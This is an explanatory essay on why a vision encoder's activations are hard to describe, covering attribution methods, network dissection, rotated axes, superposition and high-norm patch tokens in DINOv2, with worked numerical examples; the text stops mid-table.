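# Why it is hard to represent what a vision encoder encodes

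## Vision encoders and the explanation of their predictions

A vision encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A classifier can then turn these vectors into a label such as "dog", and a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images, can process them along with the words of a question. Nothing marks what each number represents, and most methods for explaining vision models start from the prediction. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, point out that the encoder itself has received comparatively little attention, and they suspect this is because there is no usable description of its content.

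### From pixels to vectors

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, which are numbers learned in training. The network slides the filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form a new grid called a feature map, whose values are high wherever the local pattern fits the filter. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer example, begins with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, which produce 64 feature maps, or channels, as *Deep Affect Prediction in-the-wild* (2018) describes. Sixteen blocks follow, in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block applies three more convolutions and adds the result to its own input. The grid halves in width and height from one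 stage to the next, while the number of channels doubles. The last stage produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, so each of the 49 locations has a vector of 2,048 numbers. The encoder ends by averaging these 49 vectors into one, and a final linear layer outside the encoder converts that average into 1,000 class scores.

The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches instead of sliding filters over it. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P, so the photograph gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" model), and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the tokens. The network puts one more token, the class token,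 in front of them, for a total of 197. The class token corresponds to no patch and is used to gather information about the whole image.

The tokens then pass through twelve layers, each with two steps. In the first, self-attention, the network updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on the tokens' current content. In the second, a small network transforms each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector. Self-attention spans the entire image from the first layer on, whereas a filter in an early convolutional layer covers only a small neighbourhood. A token in the last layer still corresponds to one patch, but its values may reflect distant parts of the image.

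Which part of the encoder's output is used depends on the task. A classifier typically takes the final class token, a single vector of 768 numbers. Tasks that need spatial detail take all the patch tokens, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists multimodal models among the systems that do so. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of this output for a Base model as 14 × 14 × 768, or 150,528 numbers. The photograph had the same number of values, so compression alone does not explain why the output is hard to read.

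### Activations as rows of a matrix

An activation is the vector that an encoder produces at one layer for one image or one image location. Researchers stack activations into a matrix A with one row per token and one column per dimension. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) does this for a Base-size encoder that turns each image into 261 tokens, of which 256 represent patches and five belong to no patch (a class token and four extra learned tokens called "registers"). A thousand images give a matrix with 261,000 rows and 768 columns. In a convolutional network, each grid location supplies a row.

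Nearly every method for describing an encoder works on A with the same few operations. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A direction is a vector considered apart from its length, usually written as a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8) in two dimensions. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

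| Token | Activation | Length | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine similarity to token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Tokens 1 and 2 point in the same direction but have different lengths. Token 3 is as long as token 1, but its component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is zero.

### How training shapes the vectors

In supervised training, people first label the images. The network predicts a label, and a formula measures the error. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change with a slight change in each weight. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformers this way on collections ranging from 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes to 303 million images in 18,000. This procedure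 does not reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help tell the classes apart. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) object that such labels often reduce a rich image to one concept from a fixed list.

Their alternative, DINO, uses no labels. It trains by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network, the student, learns to match the output of another copy, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's own. Training cuts several crops from an image, gives the two large ones to the teacher and all of them to the student, and penalises the student when its output for one crop differs from the teacher's output for another. The student must therefore produce much the same output for a small crop of a dog's ear as the teacher produces for the whole dog. Two adjustments to the teacher's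 output stop the pair from settling on one constant answer for every image. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a task for the patches. It hides some of them from the student, which has to match the teacher's tokens for those patches. The training set held 142 million images. Training without labels seems to make more of the scene's layout easy to read from the encoder. When Caron and colleagues turned attention maps into object masks, the overlap with the true masks was 45.9 for DINO and 27.3 for a supervised transformer, according to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). But attention maps are only one way to read an encoder, and the supervised network may hold some of the same information elsewhere.

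Contrastive image-text training uses a second encoder to turn each caption into a vector of the same length as the image's. Training raises the similarity of vectors from matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports training CLIP this way on 400 million pairs. CLIP's loss compares each pair with the others in the batch. SigLIP, introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), instead classifies each pair separately as matching or mismatched, based on the dot product of the two vectors. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions limit what an encoder retains, because a caption only approximates its image. *SigLIP 2*, by Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), partly addresses this concern by adding a captioning task and, for the last fifth of training,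 self-distillation and masked prediction.

Allakhverdov and colleagues compared the two SigLIP generations by freezing each encoder, training a second network to rebuild photographs from its patch vectors, and measuring how closely the rebuilt images resembled the originals. The images rebuilt from SigLIP 2 were closer at all four resolutions. The comparison is imperfect because the two encoders learned from different subsets of the same image-text collection, and SigLIP 2 itself provided one of the measures of resemblance. Still, the result fits the argument about captions, since the architecture is the same and the training objective appears to determine how much of the picture can be recovered.

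### Encoders in use in 2026

DINOv3 had become a common choice by 2026. Siméoni and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model and distilled it into smaller transformers and convolutional networks. *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses four of these as strong general-purpose baselines for ultrasound, *GramLoop* (2026) builds on a frozen DINOv3, and *HERO* (2026) borrows part of DINOv3's training recipe for tissue images. *BiCLIP* (2026) still uses the original SigLIP, an image-text model. SigLIP 2 keeps the same architecture so that existing users can swap in the new weights.

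The training of DINOv3 showed that good accuracy on whole images is weak evidence about what the individual patch vectors hold. During long training runs, image classification from the class token kept improving, while segmentation from the patch tokens got worse after roughly 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between one patch and all the others and found that the maps were clean at first but later showed high similarity to irrelevant patches. The patch tokens also grew more similar to the class token. To counter this, Gram anchoring takes the matrix of all dot products between an image's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and pulls it towards the same matrix from an earlier checkpoint with cleaner patch similarities. The vectors can change as long as their similarities to one another are preserved. According to *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*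 (2026), this alone does not guarantee that one can recover pixel-level properties from the patches or match the same spot across two views.

### Attribution: which pixels raised this output?

The best-known explanations of vision models are attributions, which mark the input pixels that most influenced a given output. Attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained network without changing its weights. This is an advantage over redesigning and retraining a network to produce its own explanations, because those explanations may not hold for the original network.

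The simplest attribution would be the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this fails with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit for an output that it plainly produced. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line to the actual image x:

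$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only integrated gradients satisfies their axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and it provides repaired sets of axioms.

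*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It computes how strongly each feature map affects the score of a chosen class and averages this over the map to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which gives a coarse heatmap. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, and the heatmap for "boxer" does the reverse. The encoder's activations are identical in both cases, and only the chosen class differs.

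For ResNet-50, we can work out exactly what a Grad-CAM heatmap leaves out. The network averages its 49 final vectors and then applies a linear layer, so the Grad-CAM value at each location is, up to a constant, the dot product of that location's activation with the weight vector of the chosen class, or zero if the product is negative. Suppose the three tokens in the table were three such locations and the class weights were (0.6, 0.8). The heatmap values would be 5, 10 and 0, so the third location would be blank even though its activation is substantial.

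Drawing a heatmap for every class would not help either. A thousand classes supply at most a thousand independent directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, so activations could vary along at least 1,048 other directions without changing any heatmap or class score. How much an encoder stores in those directions has to be measured, and a supervised encoder may store little. DINO encoders have no classes of their own, so the user also has to choose what the heatmaps should explain.

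Integrated Gradients has the same limit because one of its axioms requires zero attribution for any input on which the output does not depend. Attribution can still reveal that a classifier relies on context. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, the pixels that supported "cabbage butterfly" included the leaf. But the leaf appears because it raised the butterfly score, and it would not appear if the encoder represented it in full detail and the classifier ignored it. Attribution maps also give locations without content, or in the terms of Fel and colleagues, "where" without "what". Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, add that Grad-CAM suggests a hypothesis about why a model gave its answer but offers no natural way to test it.

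Selvaraju and colleagues observe that Grad-CAM works for any differentiable output, so a researcher could bypass the classifier by choosing a single unit inside the encoder and mapping the parts of the image that raise its activation. The heatmap would then describe the encoder and would not depend on a label. However, it would be informative only to someone who already knew what the unit represented, and many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

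## What a usable description of encoder content must provide

The suspicion that encoders receive less attention because nobody can describe their content rests on a short argument, which Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*, use to motivate a clustering method. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Explaining an encoder's predictions leaves much of its content unexplained.
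2. The raw activations contain all of that content, but nobody can read them.
3. Inspecting an encoder therefore requires another description of its content, one that is both effective and cheap.
4. No such description has been available, which is "likely" why researchers have studied perception (what the encoder extracts from an image) less than prediction.

Boubekki and colleagues assert this in their introduction and do not measure it. They leave the step about raw activations implicit.

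### A bottleneck in the explanation

The bottleneck in this argument is between the encoder and the person inspecting it. However much the encoder holds, the person learns only what the available descriptions convey. The word "bottleneck" has three other uses in machine learning, none of which refers to this problem.

A bottleneck layer has fewer numbers than the layers around it. A typical block in the first stage of ResNet-50 reduces 256 channels to 64, applies its 3 × 3 filters to those, and expands the result back to 256. This saves computation, but the 64 channels are no easier to interpret than the 256.

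The information bottleneck principle is a criterion for what a representation should keep. Given an input X and a target Y, such as a label, the best representation T is the one that minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β is the weight given to information about the target. An encoder could minimise this expression and still produce vectors that nobody can interpret.

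A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named properties, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those properties alone. Learning to predict the properties requires supervised training on images annotated with concepts (*CEIR*, 2023). The model is designed so that people can read the properties it uses, but these usually describe a new network rather than an existing encoder. Stevens and colleagues mention later work that converts existing models instead of training new ones. A converted model still classifies through its list of concepts, and the original encoder may encode much that is not on the list.

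### What explanations of predictions miss

ResNet-50 can encode information that cannot be recovered from its class scores, and evidence from DINOv2 suggests that encoders do hold such information. Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break DINOv2's activations into 32,000 recurring patterns and measured how much each pattern contributed to classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The three tasks used different patterns, often with little overlap, so an explanation of only the classifier's outputs would miss much of what depth estimation uses. The exact patterns depend partly on the autoencoder, but the differences between tasks are probably not due entirely to it.

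Attribution can bypass the prediction, though, and it can do so without singling out one unit of the encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, replace the class score with a number computed from the representation itself. If f(x) is the encoder's vector for the image x, they define

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle$$

which is the dot product of the fixed vector f(x) with the vector of a variable image x̃. They then apply an ordinary attribution method to g. If f(x) = (3, 4), g equals three times the first component plus four times the second, so larger components count for more. With Integrated Gradients, the pixel scores add up to the squared length of f(x), here 25, minus the value of g for the baseline image.

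A user can thus draw a heatmap for a DINO encoder without choosing a class, but the heatmap still has only one number per pixel. An encoder that represents a patch as "fur" could produce the same map as one that represents it as "dog". Crabbé and van der Schaar also rank training images by their importance for a given representation. This comes closer to describing content, but the user has to guess what the top-ranked images have in common. Attribution therefore leaves the content unexplained, whether or not it starts from a prediction.

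### Complete but unreadable activations

The final activations are complete in the narrow sense that a classifier or language model using the encoder receives nothing else about the image. But they do not show how the encoder computed them, or what information earlier layers held and later layers dropped.

An encoder's raw activations are almost certainly unreadable. The Base-size DINOv2 encoder that Fel and colleagues studied produces 261 × 768 = 200,448 numbers per image at a single layer, with no known meanings. Crabbé and van der Schaar contrast the axes of a representation with the two outputs of a prostate cancer risk model, which are the probabilities of death with and without treatment. A doctor knows what each output means and can subtract one from the other to get the effect of treatment.

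Some training methods are designed to give the axes a meaning. Disentangled autoencoders, for example, are trained to rebuild images while keeping factors such as shape and size in separate components. When Crabbé and van der Schaar drew heatmaps for individual components of such networks, how interpretable the maps were seemed unrelated to how strongly the networks separated the factors.

Activations can be turned into something readable. One method, used in the DINO work, reduces each patch vector to its three main directions of variation and displays them as red, green and blue. The resulting picture often shows the layout of the scene well, but for a Base-size encoder it discards the other 765 directions. The picture is therefore a second description of the kind the argument requires, though a very partial one.

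### Whether inspection needs one cheap description

Many inspections need no general description. To find out whether a chest X-ray encoder records which hospital took the image, an inspector can train a probe for that one property. But the inspector has to suspect that property first, and a major reason to inspect a model is to find faults that nobody suspected.

It is less clear that the description must take little computation to produce. Fel and colleagues grouped about 365 million activations, from 1.4 million images at 261 tokens each, into 128,000 clusters, then trained their autoencoder for 50 passes over the data. That is a lot of computation for one layer of one encoder, but they published the result, so other users of DINOv2 need not repeat it. Reducing the computation matters most for the many models with few users. A hospital that has fine-tuned its own encoder, for example,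 would have to do the work itself.

Perhaps no single description can serve every purpose. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) suggests that the best way to evaluate an explanation could depend on the application, the data, the user's background knowledge and the question. A radiologist looking for missed fractures and an engineer debugging a robot may well want different descriptions of the same encoder. The finding that different tasks use different patterns in DINOv2 seems to support this.

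But Fel and colleagues obtained that finding from one shared dictionary. If a task's output is a linear function of the activations, it can also be written as a weighted sum of the dictionary's coefficients, with different weights for each task. The radiologist and the engineer could then share a description and read different parts of it. This reply works for linear tasks, but it does not cover a language model that processes the vectors through many nonlinear layers. It also assumes that the dictionary has kept what both users need.

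### Why perception received less study than prediction

Methods for describing what an encoder encodes have existed for years, so the claim that no description has been available is not literally true. Stevens and colleagues trace feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen unit, back to 2009. Network dissection, which matches individual units to labelled concepts, dates from 2017. Both methods have serious weaknesses. Stevens and colleagues say the generated images can be unrealistic or misleading, and Boubekki and colleagues add that the optimisation that produces them is unstable. The claim makes sense only if it means that encoders received a smaller share of the research because the available descriptions were not good enough.

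Nauta and colleagues come closest to measuring that share. They collected 606 papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining models. Most of these methods explained single predictions, and the most common type of explanation was feature importance, which includes heatmaps. This fits the claim but does not establish it, because the review covers all kinds of data and ends a year before DINO appeared. It also sorts methods by whether they explain a single prediction or a whole model, not by whether they explain predictions or encoders.

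Even if the disparity is real, it may instead have arisen because people affected by a model mostly ask about its decisions. A patient wants to know why a scan led to a diagnosis, and Boubekki and colleagues themselves observe that explainable AI developed alongside regulation of machine learning, especially in areas such as healthcare and surveillance. The researchers who coined the term "explainable AI" already described the ideal as a chain of reasoning that ends in the system's behaviour. This demand could have produced the same disparity even if an excellent description of encoders had existed. A single encoder now serves many systems, from medical imaging to robotics, so a defect in it may affect them all, and explaining their decisions one system at a time is a roundabout way to find it. That is a good reason to inspect encoders today, but it does little to explain why researchers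 neglected them earlier.

Predictions are also easier to check. A photograph of a dog has a correct label, and a researcher can hide the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and see whether the score for that label falls. A vector of 768 numbers has no known correct answer to compare a description against. I expect this would have mattered less if people had more often known what a good description would look like.

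The review by Nauta and colleagues suggests that researchers often did without such checks. One in three papers relied entirely on examples that looked convincing, and only one in five ran a user study. A heatmap that looks reasonable may show only that the classifier is accurate, and some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which just marks outlines. Encoders lack both a check and a description, and the two problems are hard to separate because there is nothing to check until someone proposes a description.

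Timing also does not show whether poor descriptions or low demand held back work on encoders. The work should have grown once better tools appeared if descriptions were the obstacle, or once people began to use encoders without a fixed classifier if demand was. These changes came close together, since DINOv2 and the work on language models that made sparse autoencoders popular both date from 2023. The claim that poor descriptions held back the work remains a plausible guess, but a good description would be worth having even if the guess is wrong.

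### Six criteria for a description

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties for judging an explanation. Stevens and colleagues say that people should be able to interpret an explanation, test it with controlled experiments, and use it to intervene precisely in the model. These lists suggest six criteria when adapted to encoders.

*Coverage* means that the description can include properties that no one chose in advance. If an X-ray encoder separates images by scanner manufacturer, a checklist of lungs, ribs and heart would miss this, however accurate each entry was.

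*Fidelity* is the degree to which the description preserves what the activations contain. The usual measure is R², which compares each activation aᵢ with the version âᵢ that one can rebuild from the description:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

where ā is the mean activation. A high value can hide an important loss. Take four activations, (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and a description that keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero. The squared errors add up to 4 and the total variation is 404, so R² is 0.99. If the second number indicated a small tumour, the description would have lost the tumour completely. The dictionary for DINOv2 reached an R² above 0.88, and the figure alone cannot show whether the remainder is noise. This is where the experiments that Stevens and colleagues call for are useful: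 changing one part of a description and observing a task's output shows whether that part matters to the task.

*Readability* requires that a person can tell what each part of the description stands for and can take in the parts together. *Stability* requires that repeated runs of a method on the same encoder give the same units. If one run divides dogs by breed and another by body part, the units depend on chance as well as on the encoder.

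*Dependence on the trained weights* means that the description changes when random weights replace the learned ones. Boubekki and colleagues tested this by checking how often a cluster of image regions matched the position of an object. On one image collection, the rate was 68.7% with a trained small transformer, 45.2% with random weights, and 43.1% with a method that groups pixels by colour and position without using a network. They picked the best-fitting cluster for each image, which raises all these scores. Without the comparison, someone could easily have taken 45% as evidence of what an encoder had learned.

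The *resources* needed to produce a description include images, labels, computation and people's time. At one minute per unit, naming the 32,000 units of the DINOv2 dictionary would take about 533 hours.

### Conflicts between the criteria

Three simple descriptions show how hard it is to satisfy all six criteria together.

| Criterion | Raw activations | Caption written by a person | Checklist of 20 properties, estimated from activations |
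|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Full | Whatever the writer notices | Only the 20 properties |
| Fidelity | Perfect | Very low | Low |
| Readability | None | High | High |
| Stability | Perfect | Varies with the writer | Usually high |
| Dependence on trained weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost | Very low | A little human time | Labelled images for each property |

The caption "a dog on a beach" fits an enormous number of photographs with different activations, so nobody could rebuild an activation from it. It would also stay the same if someone replaced the encoder with an untrained one. Descriptions between a caption and the full activations still lose some detail or readability. The DINOv2 dictionary uses about eight units per token, or 2,088 entries for an image with 261 tokens. That is far fewer than the 200,448 numbers in the full activations, but it is still far too many for a person to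 read, and it leaves out some of the variation in the activations.

A description can also be readable without reflecting the encoder. Explain Any Concept, a method that Boubekki and colleagues discuss, takes its image regions from the Segment Anything Model, a separate network that outlines objects. The regions look sensible because that network outlines objects well, but they may not match how the inspected encoder divides the scene. User studies may not reveal this problem. Nauta and colleagues report the concern that such studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect over methods that reflect the network more closely.

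Greater stability can also require more computation or make reconstruction less accurate. The clustering method of Boubekki and colleagues uses k-means by default, which is fast but starts from random positions. They noticed little variation between runs, but offer hierarchical clustering as an alternative that gives the same result every time and takes much more computation. Fel and colleagues made their dictionary more reproducible by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. This restriction cannot improve the best possible reconstruction of the training data, and it may make it worse.

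## Why neurons and patches cannot be read directly

A vision encoder's activations cannot be read reliably neuron by neuron or patch by patch. A neuron is one entry of an activation. In a convolutional layer it corresponds to one channel, which researchers also call a unit or a filter. Boubekki and colleagues recall that early work on deep networks started from the intuition that each neuron carries specific information. If that were true, raw activations would need no second description, because a person could label the 768 neurons of a Base-size encoder once and then use those labels to read the activations for any image. In a vision transformer, each patch token comes from a known part of the image, but that location is not a reliable guide to what the token encodes.

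### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Activation maximisation looks for an image x that makes the activation aₖ(x) of neuron k as large as possible. It usually starts from random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step it computes how aₖ would change with each pixel, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises aₖ, and repeats. Most versions subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images, weighted by a number λ:

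$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty partly determines the result, but without it the result often looks like noise. A simpler approach is to search a photo collection for the images that activate the neuron most. Either way, a person has to decide what the images have in common, and images of bicycle wheels could suggest "wheel", "circle" or "spokes".

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a comparison against labelled images. Their collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and scenes, and most of its labels mark exact pixels. For each unit k, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, marked the area above the threshold as a mask Mₖ, and compared it with the labelled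 area L_c of each concept c:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This is the shared area divided by the combined area, both summed over the images, so a perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two 100-pixel regions pass it if they share eight pixels (8/192 ≈ 0.042). Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

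In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, the first two layers mostly contained colour and texture detectors, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. In a version trained on scenes, human raters agreed with a person's description of 194 of the 256 fifth-layer units. For those 194 units, the raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of those written by people. Most units therefore seemed to have a meaning that people could name, but the raters saw only the image regions that activated each unit most.

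Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argued that such extreme examples favour units that are easy to interpret. They used the Broden images to test whether one filter is enough for a concept. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they compared the best single filter with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

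Here Aₖ(x) is the filter's feature map and Tₖ is its threshold. The bracket equals 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its fifth.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A single filter is just a combination whose other weights are all zero, so a combination can lose only if its training goes wrong. The losses occurred mostly for concepts with few training images or very small objects. The size of the gains is better evidence. Combinations performed roughly two to four times as well as single filters in supervised networks, and five to six times as well in self-supervised ones. In AlexNet's fifth layer, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.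 The best single filter for "dog" failed to mark anything in many dog images, because its activation never reached the threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share filters. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable there because the layer had only 64 filters for 682 concepts. In the later layers, however, a substantial fraction of the filters were not the best choice for any concept.

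It can be hard to decide whether a neuron that responds to several kinds of object is polysemantic. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detected the torsos of farm animals, a single concept that was missing from the list of labels. Bau and colleagues show a unit in another network that responded to white ellipsoids and to jets, which may also have a common shape. The number of neurons counted as polysemantic therefore depends partly on which concepts the observer has words for.

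### Why the axes are arbitrary

Even if an encoder represents every feature cleanly, its neurons may not. Suppose the activations are the rows of a matrix A and the next layer is linear, with weights W, so its output is AW. For any invertible matrix R,

$$(AR)(R^{-1}W) = AW$$

A network with activations AR, whose next layer has weights R⁻¹W, thus gives exactly the same outputs as the original, although all its neurons may have different values. A rotation is the simplest case because it preserves lengths and angles. Take an encoder with two neurons, one for "fur" and one for "wheel", and rotate its activations by 45 degrees:

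| | Original | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for fur | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activation for wheel | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Weights of the next layer | (2, −1) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| Output for fur | 2 | 2 |
| Output for wheel | −1 | −1 |

In the rotated version, the second neuron has the value 0.71 for both fur and wheels, so it looks polysemantic. The two features are as distinct as before, but their directions no longer coincide with the neurons.

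Some training objectives have the same value when a model's vectors are rotated. CLIP's loss, for example, depends on dot products between image vectors and caption vectors, which do not change if the same rotation is applied to both. The loss therefore does not favor one set of axes over another for the final image vector.

The argument weakens when a network processes each neuron separately. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces every negative entry with zero. It leaves both original activations in the table unchanged, but it turns the rotated wheel activation into (0, 0.71). Rotating this back gives (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of fur and wheel. Training a network with ReLU can therefore favour features that line up with the neurons.

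Bau and colleagues tested an earlier claim that random combinations of a network's units are as interpretable as the units themselves. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer and repeated Network Dissection. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops, which is evidence against the claim. The rotation need not change the network's predictions, because the next layer can undo it. The experiment does not show why individual units are more interpretable, though ReLU is a plausible cause. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training, also reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that this is because it lets training rotate the axes of the representation more easily.

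The neurons of a convolutional network can be much more meaningful than arbitrary axes but still too entangled to give a full description. The case for reading neurons is weaker in a vision transformer, because each layer normalises the token's vector and then applies linear maps to it, while the elementwise nonlinearity acts on a separate set of neurons inside the layer.

Fel and colleagues found some evidence for this in DINOv2. They measured how concentrated each direction in their dictionary was on a few neurons, using a score that is 1 for a single neuron and about 0.20 for a random direction. The dictionary's directions scored only slightly higher than random ones. The method that produced the dictionary may have influenced this result, but the result gives no sign that neurons are the right units.

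### More features than neurons

Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need for a complex scene. Finding the right rotation would not remove this limit, because there would still be only as many axes as neurons. A network could get around it through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe superposition as closely related to polysemantic neurons and as efficient for compression.

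Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction:

| Active features | Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
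| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, so setting negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. When two are active, each has a reading of 0.5 because the other interferes, and the third has a reading of −1. The readings still identify the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

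Recovering the features from an activation depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. Adding the same amount of all three features to any mixture leaves the activation unchanged. The activation (0.5, 0.87) could therefore come from features 1 and 2 at strength 1, or from features 1 and 2 at strength 2 together with feature 3 at strength 1. Someone who knows that at most two features are active, and never with negative strength, can rule out the second mixture.

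Neither of the two neurons represents a single feature. The first has the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and the second has 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Rotating the axes cannot fix this, because there are three features and only two axes. A description of this layer would need three units, one more than the layer has neurons.

Features interfere less in larger spaces. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in magnitude. If eight features with random directions are active at strength 1, the reading for an inactive feature will typically be about √8 × 0.036 ≈ 0.10 above or below zero, which is easy to tell apart from 1. If 400 are active, the interference rises to about 0.72, and a single reading becomes unreliable. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so an encoder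 could in principle store far more than 768 features as long as few of them are active at once.

The linear representation hypothesis makes a formal claim about whether real encoders do this. Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to show that they do, because the 45-degree rotation produced a polysemantic neuron with only two features in two dimensions.

### Why a patch token need not describe its patch

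Self-attention mixes the tokens, so a patch token may lose details of its own patch as it gains information about the rest of the image.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer. Most of its output tokens had norms, or lengths, below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as ordinary tokens and mostly occurred in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

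Darcet and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen property from activations, to find out what these tokens contained:

| Property predicted from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Pixels of its own patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class of the whole image | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
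| Aircraft model | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

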